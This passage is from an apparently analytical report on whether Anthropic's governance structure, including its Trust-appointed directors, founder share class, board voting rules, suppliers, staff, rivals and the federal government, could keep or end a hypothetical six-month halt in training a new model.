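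The higher rate on the full $42 billion would cost Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a year, which it could pay. The discount would cost other stockholders more, because Broadcom would receive about $49 billion of stock for $42 billion of debt. A halt in training would trigger these terms only if revenue fell short, but managers close to missing a condition would have a strong reason to release a new model sooner.

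Other partners have mixed interests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A halt that lowered Anthropic's share price would hurt them as investors, but their own models would gain ground. SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models, expects about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic once it has delivered all the agreed capacity, or nearly $19 billion over six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). These contracts oblige Anthropic to pay for the machines, but nobody has reported a clause that obliges it to train models on them.

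Anthropic's main protection against its partners is having enough money to refuse new terms. The special shares give narrower protection, because a supplier that offered easier payments in return for a new chief executive or a restart of development would have to persuade a board on which it controlled no seats. But the founders could refuse such an offer just as well without the Trust.

### Staff and rivals

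Neither special share can keep employees from leaving, and California does not generally enforce agreements that forbid them to join a competitor. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders cannot sell the bulk of their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, a period that ends in mid-May 2027. Many employees would therefore become free to sell most of their stock in the middle of the halt, when a rival might offer them a model to work on. Anthropic has set aside up to 2.95 billion shares for a new equity plan, so it could give people stock to stay, which would dilute its other stockholders. If the founders supported the halt, employees who disagreed would also lack an obvious leader like the one OpenAI's staff had in Sam Altman.

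Rivals could keep training models during a pause. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Many customers pay only for what they use, so they could switch quickly to a better model. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* (2026).

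There is a little evidence of how falling behind affects Anthropic's business. Mowshowitz thinks the company went through a rough patch in the third quarter of 2026, when its models compared less well with OpenAI's in practical use. Its revenue growth slowed, but was still 47% in three months. A six-month halt would probably do more damage, because rivals could release several models before Anthropic finished its next one. The trustees have no power over those rivals. They could refuse to treat lost market share as a sufficient reason to resume, but the halt would last only if the founders agreed.

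### Government

The federal government can pressure Anthropic without owning any shares. In February 2026 President Trump barred federal agencies from using Claude, and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this followed an unusually public clash between the Pentagon and Amodei. The dispute was not about a pause, but officials who thought a pause was helping China could use the same methods.

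Anthropic sued. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). That took about six months, so the imagined halt might be over before a similar ruling came. In its prospectus Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It earns about 71% of its revenue in the United States, which makes it hard for the company to wait out a hostile administration.

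The government might also support a halt. By May 2026 Anthropic was talking to the White House about the cybersecurity risks of Claude Mythos, which it had not yet released widely. Officials worried about the theft of a new model might prefer that Anthropic put security in place before training it.

In a dispute with the government, Anthropic depends on the courts and on its managers' willingness to use them. The trustees could not go to court on the company's behalf, but they could encourage managers to resist, and Richard Fontaine, a trustee who runs a national security think tank, might be able to explain the decision to pause in Washington.

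### If the founders want to resume

Now suppose that in April 2027 a rival releases a much better model and the founders want to start the run, but the trustees believe the security problems remain. Much would depend on who ordered the halt in January. If Amodei ordered it on his own authority, he could end it the same way, and the trustees would have to try to force a new pause. If the board adopted a resolution that barred the run until July, or until outside evaluators confirmed that the model's weights were secure, Amodei would need a board vote to lift the ban.

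The founders would have to win that vote to resume development, and Delaware's default rule requires a majority of the directors present. If all six current directors attended, resuming would take four votes, so a three-three tie, or a three-two vote with one abstention, would keep the pause in place. The main danger to the pause would be the chief executive's second vote in a tie, if that rule survived the listing, so the trustees would want to fill the empty Class T seat before the vote.

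If the Class T directors sided with the founders, the trustees could remove them all, leaving the board without a quorum and so unable to lift the resolution. This tactic would be almost useless for forcing a pause, but it would keep an existing one in force. It would also be drastic, and a court might appoint a custodian to break the deadlock. Managers could argue that circumstances had changed and start the training run anyway, with no working board to dismiss them.

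| Pressure to end the halt | If the founders support the halt | If the founders want to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholder votes | Class F is enough to defeat them | Class F can replace only three directors, so the Trust's four seats protect the halt |
| Sale of the company | The founders can refuse | Class T directors can refuse |
| Suits over the balancing duty | Section 365 protects the directors | Section 365 still protects directors who vote to continue the halt |
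| Suppliers | Cash allows managers to refuse | The cash remains, but managers can cite the bills as a reason to resume |
| Staff | Founders can ask people to stay | Founders can lead people out |
| Government | Managers can go to court | Managers may welcome the pressure |

Once the founders want to resume, the Trust's power over four seats is the only special voting power still protecting the halt. The balancing duty would still help the directors. Each founder holds far more than the $2 million of stock needed to sue, but they would be challenging a decision they had made three months earlier, for reasons recorded in the January minutes, and would have to explain why a rival's release had made the model safer to train.

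The duty would not help the trustees stop a board that wanted to resume. The Trust owns one share with no economic rights, far short of either 2% of the company or $2 million of stock, so it apparently could not sue under Section 367. It would need an ally with enough stock to sue, such as a pension fund. Even then, the generous standard that protected the directors' decision to stop in January would also protect a decision to resume in April.

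The founders could also try to override the Trust with the help of employees. Loyal Class T directors could probably block that, but if the Trust's documents allow an override without the board, the founders could then elect directors who would start the run.

The founders' strongest threat would be to leave with a large part of the staff, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Anthropic's founders would have more to lose, because they can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving the company, and Class F would begin to expire if five of the seven left. The Trust would keep its four seats and could still stop Anthropic from training the model, but the founders could start again elsewhere.

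The Class F vote follows the majority of the founders, so if they had split four to three in favour of the pause, one founder changing sides would turn that vote against it. This would not immediately remove the directors chosen by the trustees.
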